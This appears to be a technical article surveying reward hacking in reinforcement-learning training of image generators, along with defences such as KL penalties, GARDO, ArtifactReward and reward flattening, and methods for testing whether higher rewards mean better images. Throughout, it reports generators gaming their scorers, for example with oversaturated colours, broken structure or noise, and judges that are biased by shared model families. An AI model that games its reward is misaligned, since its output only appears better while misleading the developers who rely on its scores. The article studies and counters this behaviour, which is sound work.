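Some losses of quality are legitimate trade-offs. A long, legible sign takes up space, so a generator that learns to write long texts may draw less of the street behind them. The text is better, and people can disagree about whether the exchange was worth it. A generator that hacks the reward goes further than the request requires. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes generators that cover the picture with gigantic lettering to satisfy a text reward.

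Whether an output is a hack also depends on what the developer wanted. When Black and colleagues rewarded large image files, the generator ended up producing noise. Noise is a correct answer if the developer wanted only large files, but it is a hack if the images were also supposed to show the animal in the prompt.

Other cases are hard to classify even when the goal is clear. When Black and colleagues rewarded pictures of animals riding bikes or washing dishes, nearly all the images became more like cartoons. The researchers suggest that people may usually draw such scenes as cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, but only the second explanation involves a fault in the scorer.

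*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy reward as hackable if some generator that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the original generator did. Under this strict definition, a generator that exploits the scorer on some images but improves overall may not count as hacking. The definition is also hard to apply because nobody can compute the true reward, so researchers have to infer hacking from other scores and from the images.

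### Four rewards and one generator

Hong and colleagues compared how different rewards affect Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token. They trained it separately on HPS (a preference score), a detector, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and HPS combined with the detector. They planned each run to last about 3,000 steps.

Each reward mainly raised the scores most closely related to it. Training on the detector or the VLM judge raised that reward but lowered the scores for human preference, aesthetics and technical quality. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for correct objects and prompt matching. Scores in that run began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which were used only for evaluation, did not rise consistently in any run. The combined reward gave steadier but more moderate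 gains.

A fall in another score doesn't prove hacking, because a bare picture of a handbag and a toaster may deserve a low aesthetic score and still be what the user asked for. The images are clearer evidence. HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and adding the detector didn't fix this. The detector and the VLM judge produced simple scenes built around the requested objects. All four rewards produced structural errors, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

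None of these rewards reliably penalises broken structure. Hong and colleagues showed this with the same 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, which the detector often scored as ties. The table shows how other scorers did, with accuracy counting a tie as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
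| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA-Score | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| VLM judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Scorers with similar accuracies can have different faults. The detector's main fault is giving both images the same score, since it scored the clean image higher in 78% of the pairs where the scores differed. MANIQA and the aesthetic predictor scored the flawed image higher more often than the clean one, so training on them could encourage flaws. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean image 0.23 and the flawed one 0.29, while the VLM judge gave them 0.60 and 1.00.

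### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, asks an ordinary VLM whether an image contains unrealistic faults. They improve the wording of the question and leave the VLM's weights unchanged. The process starts with a plain question and about 200 generated images labelled clean or flawed. A language model reviews examples that the VLM got wrong, suggests what the question was missing and rewrites it. The program keeps the versions that best predict the labels and repeats the process.

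One finished question tells the VLM to look for irregular lighting, badly placed objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the share of probability that the VLM gives to "no":

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

The 80% accuracy in the table is a fair estimate only if the images used to write the question were separate from the test pairs.

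Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each existing reward. The table shows GPT-4o's scores for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro before and after the addition.

| Training reward | Match with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| Detector | 0.44 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| VLM judge | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
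| HPS + detector | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |

Training with HPS as the only reward made images less realistic than the original model's. Adding ArtifactReward made them more realistic than the original model's, but removed about 70% of the aesthetic gain from HPS. Hong and colleagues regard this loss as an expected trade-off, because the new images have less exaggerated colour.

Training seems to have improved the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model overall, even without ArtifactReward and despite the broken structure. GPT-4o scored every version trained without ArtifactReward above the original for prompt matching, realism and aesthetics. Adding ArtifactReward still raised the realism score under every reward. On a second benchmark, adding it to HPS raised the score for perceived quality by 0.022, but adding it to HPS and the detector raised the score by only 0.001. Models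 did the scoring on both benchmarks.

ArtifactReward reduces the blind spot for broken structure and some of the oversaturation. But it is also a VLM judge, and it failed to favour the clean image in a fifth of the pairs. Longer training could favour the flaws it misses.

### Keeping the generator close to its starting point

The KL penalty discourages large changes to the generator, whatever causes them, but it doesn't fix the scorer. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without the penalty. The table gives each model's score on the task it was trained on, then three scores measured on DrawBench's varied prompts.

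| Training reward | KL penalty | Task score | DeQA-Score | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

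The two GenEval models score equally well on the checker, but one produces much worse images. The generator could therefore reach 0.95 without losing quality, so the loss was not a necessary trade-off. It went unpenalised because the GenEval reward does not favour the model with better-looking images.

Liu and colleagues found a different failure when they trained on PickScore without the penalty. The images settled into a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. The PickScore rows don't show this loss of diversity because scores for individual images can't measure it. This limitation may also explain why Xue and colleagues, who trained mostly on preference scores, saw little difference in performance without the penalty.

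A formula makes the penalty's strengths and limits clearer. If training could find the best possible balance between the reward $r$ and the penalty, He and colleagues note, the probability of an image $x$ would be

$$p^{*}(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the original model and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. Suppose a text reader gives a clean sign 0.75 because it misreads one letter, and gives a smeared sign 1. The original model draws the clean sign 20 times as often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the higher reward multiplies the smeared sign's relative probability by about 12, so the clean sign stays ahead. With $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is about 148, and the smeared sign becomes seven times as common as the clean one. (GRPO rescales its rewards, so these values of $\beta$ aren't comparable with Flow-GRPO's.)

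The penalty therefore works best against hacks that the original model rarely produces, but it holds back rare improvements in the same way. For example, if the original model almost never draws ten cups correctly, the penalty makes this harder to learn.

Stopping training early is a simpler way to limit how much a model changes. Black and colleagues used no penalty and chose by hand the last version of each model before its images deteriorated. The right moment to stop can vary by prompt. In one of their runs, the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" had dropped by the time 25,000 rewards had been calculated. They report this sign of hacking for only that one of the four prompts.

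Black and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a KL penalty may do no more than early stopping does. Liu and colleagues disagree, because their runs with the penalty eventually reached about the same reward as those without it and kept their image quality. The penalised runs took longer, and hacking still occurred occasionally on some prompts.

### Penalising only suspicious images

He et al. designed GARDO to avoid this slowdown. They argue that only images with undeserved rewards need a penalty, so they use other scorers to try to identify those images.

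For each image, GARDO computes the share of the batch that it beats on the training reward. It then does the same for two other scorers, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, and subtracts their average:

$$U(x) = w_{\text{train}}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x) + w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big)$$

Suppose an image of a smeared sign beats 90% of the batch on text but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward. Its $U$ is 0.9 minus the average of 0.2 and 0.3, or 0.65, which is suspiciously high. At first, the KL penalty applies only to the 10% of images with the highest $U$, and this share then rises or falls with the average $U$. The aesthetics and ImageReward scores aren't part of the reward, so the generator earns nothing directly by raising them, unlike when developers combine rewards using weighted sums or gates.

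GARDO also updates the reference model, from which the penalty measures the generator's divergence. It replaces the reference with the current generator whenever the divergence passes a threshold, and otherwise after 100 update steps. The penalty then no longer pulls the generator back towards an original model it has already surpassed.

The table compares versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps on the GenEval reward. Variety is the average distance between images generated from the same prompt, measured with the image network DINOv3. The run with an ordinary penalty also omitted the division by the group's spread.

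| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 20.0 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached 0.95 as fast as training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage, though its HPSv3 score is still below the original model's. HPSv3 and PickScore are the fairer tests, because the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward help decide which images GARDO penalises. GARDO's main advantage over an ordinary penalty is speed, since Liu and colleagues also reached 0.95 with an ordinary penalty and little loss of quality, but after much longer training.

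Dividing by the group's spread can magnify trivial differences. Without any penalty, leaving out this division raised HPSv3 only slightly, from 6.73 to 6.91.

The weaker constraint also gave the generator more freedom to learn. He et al. trained models on prompts for one to nine objects and tested them on prompts for ten. The original model produced the right number of objects 1% of the time, GRPO with a fairly strong penalty 9%, GRPO without a penalty 28% and GARDO 38%.

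The gate can catch a hack only if the other scorers give the result low scores. Two of the scorers that Hong and colleagues tested are the ones GARDO uses, and they scored the flawed image higher in 58% and 31% of pairs, so warped objects could often escape the penalty. Each time the moving reference is replaced, the penalty stops counting the distance already travelled, so a fault that grows slowly can become part of the reference. GARDO's text training shows a hint of such drift. Between steps 600 and 1,400, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60.

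### Loss of diversity

A generator can lose variety even if the scorer makes no mistakes. The reward applies to one image at a time, so repeating whichever image scores best gives the highest average reward. Suppose a prompt allows either a watercolour scoring 0.80 or a photograph scoring 0.81. With no penalty, the optimal generator produces the photograph every time. A KL penalty protects variety well when scores are this close. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula above makes the photograph only about 10% more likely than before, relative to the watercolour.

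GARDO adds a separate diversity term. It measures the distance $d_i$ from each image to the most similar other image in its group, again with DINOv3, and changes the advantage to

$$A_i' = \begin{cases} A_i\, d_i & \text{if } A_i > 0 \\ A_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If two images both have an advantage of 1 but their distances are 0.3 and 0.1, the more unusual one gets three times as much reinforcement. Being unusual doesn't help an image with a below-average reward, so the generator isn't rewarded for strange failures. A developer who adds a diversity bonus to the reward, as Krea did for its prompt-writing model, has to choose the bonus's weight, but multiplying the advantage by the distance avoids that choice.

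In the GenEval experiment, the term raised variety from 20.0 to 25.0 (the original model scored 21.8) and raised HPSv3 from 8.61 to 9.27. But DINOv3 supplies both the training signal and the measure of variety, so part of the increase in variety may come from differences that DINOv3 detects but people wouldn't notice or want. For example, a generator could change the background from image to image and keep drawing the same face.

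The term also doesn't always prevent the loss of variety. When He and colleagues applied GARDO to DiffusionNFT, which trains only on finished images, variety fell by a third, from 21.8 to 14.6, while the HPSv3 quality score rose to 12.17. Without any penalty, variety fell to 11.8.

### Flattening the reward

Methods that backpropagate through a reward model are open to a more direct form of hacking, because some pixel changes raise the score a lot without improving the picture. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) compares this to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, where tiny pixel changes alter the predicted label.

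Their method, published in March 2026, scores an image by the worst result within a small neighbourhood:

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert < \rho} r(x + \delta) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert \nabla r(x) \rVert}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change to the image and $\rho$ limits its size. Suppose image A scores 0.30 and the worst allowed change lowers that to 0.29, while image B scores 0.33 but can drop to 0.25. Ordinary training favours B, whose high score depends on a fragile pattern of pixels, while the flattened reward favours A because its worst-case score is higher.

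In practice, the program takes one step in the direction that lowers the score fastest and calculates the training gradient there. Kim and Sim do the same with the generator's weights. They shift the weights in the direction that most reduces the reward, generate an image with them, and use the resulting gradient to update the original weights. The reward model does not have to be retrained.

In one experiment, researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked the reward's sharpness, meaning how far it could drop under a small change. PickScore and ImageReward tended to fall as sharpness increased, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67 respectively. Sharpness rose and the scores fell during the same training, so the correlations alone don't show that sharpness caused the decline.

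The comparisons with and without flattening are better evidence. Without flattening, AlignProp, which backpropagates through a varying number of denoising steps, raised the HPSv2.1 score (multiplied by 100 here) on the HPD test prompts from 23.57 to 24.93. But PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21, a sign of hacking. With flattening, HPSv2.1 reached 32.02 and PickScore 21.53. The training reward rose too, so flattening did more than hold the generator back. Flattening either the image or the weights alone gave most of this gain.

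Other methods had less room to improve. With ReFL on the same prompts, PickScore rose from 21.96 to 22.13. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, it rose from 22.37 to 22.41, about the same as the untrained model's 22.40. Kim and Sim also ran a human study, but they treat it only as supporting evidence because it had 17 participants.

Flattening removes rewards that depend on fragile details, but it can't remove a broad preference such as one for oversaturated images, because a tiny change to the pixels leaves an image oversaturated. It also doesn't teach a preference model to tell left from right. Kim and Sim tested it only with methods that use reward gradients and left policy-gradient methods for future work. A detector's count has no useful gradient, so GRPO with the GenEval reward would need another way to find the worst nearby score.

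### Rewards from the generator's own confidence

A developer can reward the generator for its confidence in its own images instead of using an outside scorer. This avoids relying on a detector that misses some flaws or a preference model with learned biases. But training now changes the scorer along with the images, and the generator can raise its score by producing images it can easily be confident about. In *CANDOR*, this led to plain images and a much lower GenEval score.

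*CANDOR*'s replacement reward measures how much more accurately the generator reconstructs an image with the prompt than without it. An empty background is easy to reconstruct either way, so its effect on the reward should largely cancel out. The generator's errors in interpreting prompts do not cancel out. If it mixes up left and right, the reward may be as high for the wrong layout as for the correct one. This may be one reason the replacement reward raised the GenEval score far less than training on an outside check does.

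Research on language models points to the same limit. Wang and colleagues report in their survey of reward hacking that a model judging its own answers often fails to become a reliable judge without external human preferences.

### Updating the scorer

Most of these defences leave the scorer fixed while the generator's images drift away from the scorer's training images. Developers can instead collect images from the current generator, label the new faults and update the scorer. ArtifactReward suits this well because it needs only about 200 examples and a new question.

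The source of the labels matters because, as Wang and colleagues warn, a scorer and a generator that adapt to each other can settle on shared mistakes. If LLaVA labelled the turtle pictures, for example, it could mark "sixx ttutttas" as a correct count, and the updated scorer would learn the same error. A human labeller would have to count eight turtles in the picture.

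## Testing whether a higher reward means better images

Because of reward hacking, the training reward can rise without the images improving. Suppose half of a generator's images are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right images and 10% of the wrong ones. The average score is 50%. Training then changes only the wrong images, which are still wrong afterward, but the checker now accepts 60% of them. The average score rises to 75%, although the share of right images is still half.

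Testing on held-out prompts, which were not used in training, would not expose this. Such a test can show whether the generator learned a skill or only certain prompts, and Liu and colleagues ran one with 20 kinds of object that their model had not trained on. But if the same checker scores the new images, it will make the same mistakes, and the generator in the example would probably score about 75% again.

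A held-out scorer, one not used in training, can expose faults specific to the training reward. Hong and colleagues found declines in other scores this way. The check works less well when the held-out scorer resembles the training reward. Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) point out in *DynEval* that detector-based checkers often misjudge artistic styles that are rare in the detectors' training data, so a different detector may make the same mistakes.

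People can notice faults that no scorer measures, and their labels show how often each scorer is wrong. But labelling is slow, and a small human check can easily miss a difference of several points.

### How many ordinary images one trained image is worth

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, a November 2026 study by Salil Bhatnagar, combines all of these tests. It compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a public version that Liu and colleagues trained on the GenEval reward. Training is less impressive if a user could get the same result by generating a few images with the original model and keeping the best one. Bhatnagar therefore measures an exchange rate, the smallest N at which the best of N images from the original model is correct as often as a single image from the trained one.

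The 398 test prompts follow GenEval's wording, but none appeared in training. Of these, 258 combine familiar objects in harder ways, such as two kinds of object with a count for each. The other 140 use everyday objects that GenEval's detector doesn't recognize, such as crowns and sunflowers. Across both groups, 79 prompts specify a position.

Two automatic judges score the images. The detector judge applies GenEval's rules to boxes from OWLv2, a detector that was not used in training, but it keeps GenEval's CLIP colour classifier. The VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers a separate question about each requirement. An image counts as correct only if both judges pass it. A different VLM, InternVL3.5-8B, is the picker, which chooses the best of the N images. If the same model both picked and judged, it would tend to choose images it mistakes for correct ones and then pass them.

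Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar wrote down the main choices, including the picker, a budget of 16 images and one main test. This prevents a researcher from trying several budgets or judges and reporting the most favourable result. Three people who did not write the study also labelled images without knowing which model had made them.

The two judges rated a single image correct for 41.2% of prompts with the original model and 68.0% with the trained one. Generating 16 images with the original model and having the picker choose one (best-of-16) raised its score to 58.8%, still 9.3 points behind before rounding. Much of this gap came from the picker. For 75.6% of prompts, at least one of the 16 images passed both judges, but the picker often chose one that didn't. A picker that knew the judges' verdicts would need only about 7.5 images per prompt to match the trained model.

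People also judged best-of-16 from the original model worse than one image from the trained model, but by a smaller margin of 5.5 percentage points in one check and 6.5 in a second, which used a new draw of images. The table shows all their comparisons. Each figure is the original model's lead over one image from the trained model, in percentage points, so a negative figure means the trained model did better.

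| Who chose the original model's image | All prompts | No position | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM picker, from 16 (first check) | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| VLM picker, from 16 (second check) | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| Larger VLM picker, from 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| The two judges, from 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| The two judges, from 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, from 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

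The average combines two very different results. On prompts that don't specify a position, the original model's first three images included a correct one 76.2% of the time, and a single image from the trained model was correct 75.9% of the time. On prompts that do, people found a correct image among the original model's eight for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. Choosing better among the eight images could not have closed that gap, because none of the eight was correct for 38 of the 79 position prompts.

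The last row of the table is weaker evidence than the other rows. One person looked through each prompt's images in order and stopped at the first correct one, so the original model had up to eight chances to benefit from a labelling mistake. This could explain some of its lead on prompts without a position, but not its large deficit on prompts with one.

The overall exchange rate therefore depends on how many prompts specify a position. It also doesn't show that best-of-16 did much better on prompts with two counted kinds of object, such as "three books and four bottles". People judged best-of-16 correct on 36.7% of these prompts and the trained model on 18.3%. This may be because the training prompts included only one counted kind each, but Bhatnagar didn't test this.

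### Why the two judges erred in opposite directions

The next table covers the 796 images from the first human check, two for each prompt. The last two columns show how often each judge passed images that people had labeled correct or incorrect, first for best-of-16 and then for the trained model.

| Judge | Best-of-16 | Trained model | Difference | Correct images passed | Wrong images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
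| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 | – | – |
| Detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
| VLM | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |

If $a$ is the true share of correct images, $t$ the share of correct images that a judge passes and $f$ the share of wrong images it passes, then the judge's score is

$$s = t\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

For the VLM judge, wrongly passed images add $0.347 \times 29.6 = 10.3$ points to the best-of-16 score but only $0.188 \times 24.1 = 4.5$ points to the trained model's score. This difference of almost 6 points is enough to hide the gap that people see. The detector judge makes the opposite error, missing 21% of the correct best-of-16 images but only 10% of the trained model's, so it nearly doubles the gap.

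The VLM judge is too lenient because another VLM chose the images. That VLM chose each best-of-16 image over 15 others, so the wrong images among them tend to have mistakes that VLMs miss. Bhatnagar also tried Idefics3-8B, a judge from another model family, and it passed 32% of the wrong best-of-16 images and 18% of the trained model's wrong images. A Qwen judge four times as large did no better, at 33% and 15%. So a judge that is accurate on randomly chosen images can still be unreliable on images that a similar model selected.

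The detector judge passes more of the trained model's correct images by 10.8 points, and its colour check accounts for 7.7 of those points. The CLIP classifier is a likely cause because the generator trained against it, but much of the problem remained when Bhatnagar replaced it with SigLIP, a classifier trained elsewhere. On prompts with colours, the difference fell from 22.8 to 20.6 points in the first check and from 23.1 to 12.6 in the second. The generator may have learned colours that any classifier of this kind recognises easily. Using a different network is therefore not enough to make a judge independent of the reward.

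The training reward was the measure most biased toward the trained model. On prompts with familiar objects, the trained model beat best-of-16 sampling by 16.7 points on the GenEval reward but by only 5.8 points in human evaluation.

Each judge favoured the images produced with a similar scorer, which was used to train the generator in one case and to select images in the other. A VLM judge would therefore probably overrate images from a generator trained on a VLM's scores, though the experiment didn't test this.

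### New ability or more frequent success

Researchers who train language models disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes its rare successes more common. Bhatnagar cites work on both sides. Yue and colleagues found that the original model catches up with the trained one when both get many attempts, while *ProRL* reports that longer training lets a model solve problems the original could not.

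For images, Bhatnagar counted the prompts that only one model could solve. Each model generated 32 images per prompt, or 128 per prompt for the 156 hardest. Both models solved 362 prompts, and neither solved 13. The trained model alone solved 20, and the original model alone solved 3. After the labellers agreed on stricter written rules for colours and counts, the trained model alone solved 20 and the original alone solved 5.

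The original model then got 1,024 tries at each of the 20 prompts and solved ten. Eight of the ten unsolved prompts combined a position with unusual colours, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". This result makes Zhang and Liu's 31 spatial prompts weaker evidence of new ability, because the original model had failed only 32 times on each. Even a thousand failures don't prove that a model can never succeed, but a success rate of one in several hundred is of little practical use.

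The gains also don't fit a simple reweighting of the original model's images. With a yes-or-no reward and a KL penalty, ideal training would multiply the odds of a correct image by the same factor for every prompt. On average the odds rose about sixfold, but they rose more on prompts where the original model was weak. A uniform increase of that size would have made 61.5% of the trained model's images correct, but 68.0% actually were.

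Much of the change from training happens early in generation, when the layout forms. On 33 prompts with large gains, Bhatnagar let the trained model run the first 8 of 40 steps and the original model finish the image. This kept 89% of the gain, while starting with the original model and finishing with the trained one kept 30%. The early effect on layout fits the large improvement on positions.

*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) reports stronger signs that training can remove rare successes. Wang and Ying drew 128 images per prompt from each model and compared the two models at the same number of images, N. On GenEval 2, the same Flow-GRPO model led at small N but fell behind as N grew. The table shows the average score of the best of N images, on a scale from 0 to 1. QUPO is Wang and Ying's training method.

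| Images drawn per prompt | Original | Flow-GRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| 8 | 0.419 | 0.441 | 0.462 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.700 |

To explain the reversal, they rank each model's images for a prompt from worst to best. Let $\Delta Q(u)$ be the trained model's advantage at rank $u$, where 0 is the worst image and 1 the best, averaged over prompts. The trained model's lead with $N$ images is then

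$$A_N = \int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

The expected best-of-n score is an average over the model's possible images, weighted by their rank. All ranks count equally when n is 1, but the top 0.5% of images carry half the weight when n is 128. Training can therefore improve typical images and still lower the best-of-128 score if it makes the very best images rarer or worse.

Stopping training earlier didn't help. An earlier Flow-GRPO version, with a GenEval score of 0.88, fell behind the original model with only four images. QUPO instead changes the advantage, crediting each image for how much it raises the expected best score in random subsets of 1 to 16 images from its group. It beat a Flow-GRPO run of equal length at every N.

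On the written text task, the trained models' lead shrank but didn't disappear. On the human preference task, it stayed about the same, but those models were trained on PickScore and evaluated with HPSv2. Both are CLIP-based preference models, so some of that lead may come from biases they share.

Bhatnagar found that the trained model's lead shrank but never reversed as both models generated more images per prompt. When the best image was always chosen, the lead fell from 26.8 points with one image to 11.8 with 32. The prompts may explain why this differs from the GenEval 2 result, since Bhatnagar's use the templates that the model was trained on and GenEval 2's contain more requirements each.

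In Wang and Ying's main test, the same scorer picked the best image and graded it, so the test doesn't fairly measure what a user would get. They repeated it with one VLM picking the images and another grading them, and the reversal remained. Two VLMs may share mistakes, as Bhatnagar's checks show, but the bias should be less one-sided here because the same VLM picked the images for both models. The test had no human labels to check this against.

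Together, the two studies suggest that training on GenEval mostly makes the model succeed more often at what it could already sometimes do. For some layouts, the original model succeeds so rarely that there is little practical difference between raising its success rate and teaching it a new ability.

Training a model to produce good images more often is still worth the compute if the model is used enough. Best-of-16 takes 28.7 seconds per prompt on an A100 GPU, while one image from the trained model takes 1.75 seconds. The trained model therefore saves about 27 seconds per prompt, so it takes about 134,000 prompts to recover 1,000 GPU-hours of training. One of Flow-GRPO's developers estimates that the GenEval model needs about 2,000 GPU-hours, which would take 267,000 prompts to recover. Bhatnagar puts the break-even point at about 36,000 prompts for a newer method that needs only about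 90 hours on faster GPUs.

### Where a VLM judge and people disagree

*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a VLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with five people on 1,200 cases. In each case, they were given an image, its prompt and one requirement, and asked whether the image met the requirement. Gemini agreed with the human majority in 86% of cases, while a single annotator agreed with the majority of the other four in about 95%.

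The 86% makes Gemini look better than it is, because most of the images met the requirement. The published scores imply that people rejected 208 cases, and Gemini accepted 73 of these, or 35%. It rejected only about 10% of the cases that people accepted. The wrong acceptances are more worrying in a reward, because a generator can exploit them.

The 168 disagreements had these main causes:

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
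|---|---|
| Several conditions at once, or logic | 28.6% |
| Ambiguous positions, relations or actions | 24.4% |
| Borderline visual evidence | 21.4% |
| Reading written text | 13.1% |
| Subjective or vague requirement | 12.5% |

Gemini agreed with people most often about style (90%) and least often about logical reasoning (80%). People also disagreed with each other more on the kinds of requirement where Gemini did worse, so a better judge could remove only some of these errors.

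Despite its mistakes, Gemini ranked ten generators almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.96. But a high correlation is weak evidence that Gemini can detect small improvements, because the generators' human scores ranged widely, from 61% to 94%. Even Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which agreed with people in only 76% of cases, reached a correlation of 0.90. A developer comparing a generator before and after training may need to detect a difference of 5 points. Gemini underrated FLUX.2-dev by that much, ranking it sixth instead of fourth.

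### A procedure for testing a reward

A developer who has trained a generator on a new reward could test it as follows:

1. Before generating any test images, write down the prompts, the judges, the number of images and one main comparison.
2. Include prompts outside the reward's reach, such as objects its detector doesn't know, longer requests and different wording. Report each type of prompt separately, because a large gain on positions can hide a loss elsewhere.
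3. Compare one image from the trained generator with one from the original, and then with best-of-N at a budget that users could afford. Choose the original model's settings on separate prompts, so that it isn't at a disadvantage.
4. Choose a judge that works differently from both the reward and the picker. For a detector reward, this could be a VLM that answers questions about the whole image, as long as no VLM picked the images. For a VLM reward, detectors and text readers can check some prompts, and people have to check the rest.
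5. Have people label images from both generators without knowing which is which, and give both images for a prompt to the same person. In Bhatnagar's study, 398 pairs gave a margin of error of about 5 points. An earlier check of 80 pairs had a margin of about 7.5 and found a gap of only 1.3 points, too uncertain to show whether there was one. To rank ten generators reliably, Wang and colleagues recommend 600 to 800 labelled cases.
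6. Use the labels to calculate $t$ and $f$ separately for each generator. If they differ, the judge's raw comparison is biased. Rearranging the earlier formula gives a corrected accuracy, $a = (s-f)/(t-f)$, which also works for unlabelled images if the developer generated and selected them in the same way. Repeat the labelling for each new generator, since GenEval's checker drifted from human judgment as generators improved.
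7. Test appearance and variety as well as accuracy. In Bhatnagar's study, the LAION predictor gave the original and trained models nearly equal scores, but nobody asked people which images looked better. A measure of variety counted about 3.1 clearly different images among 32 from the trained model, compared with 4.3 from the original.
8. Repeat the checks at several points during training, choose a version using one set of prompts and report its results on another. If the reward keeps rising after people stop seeing any improvement, update the scorer before training further.
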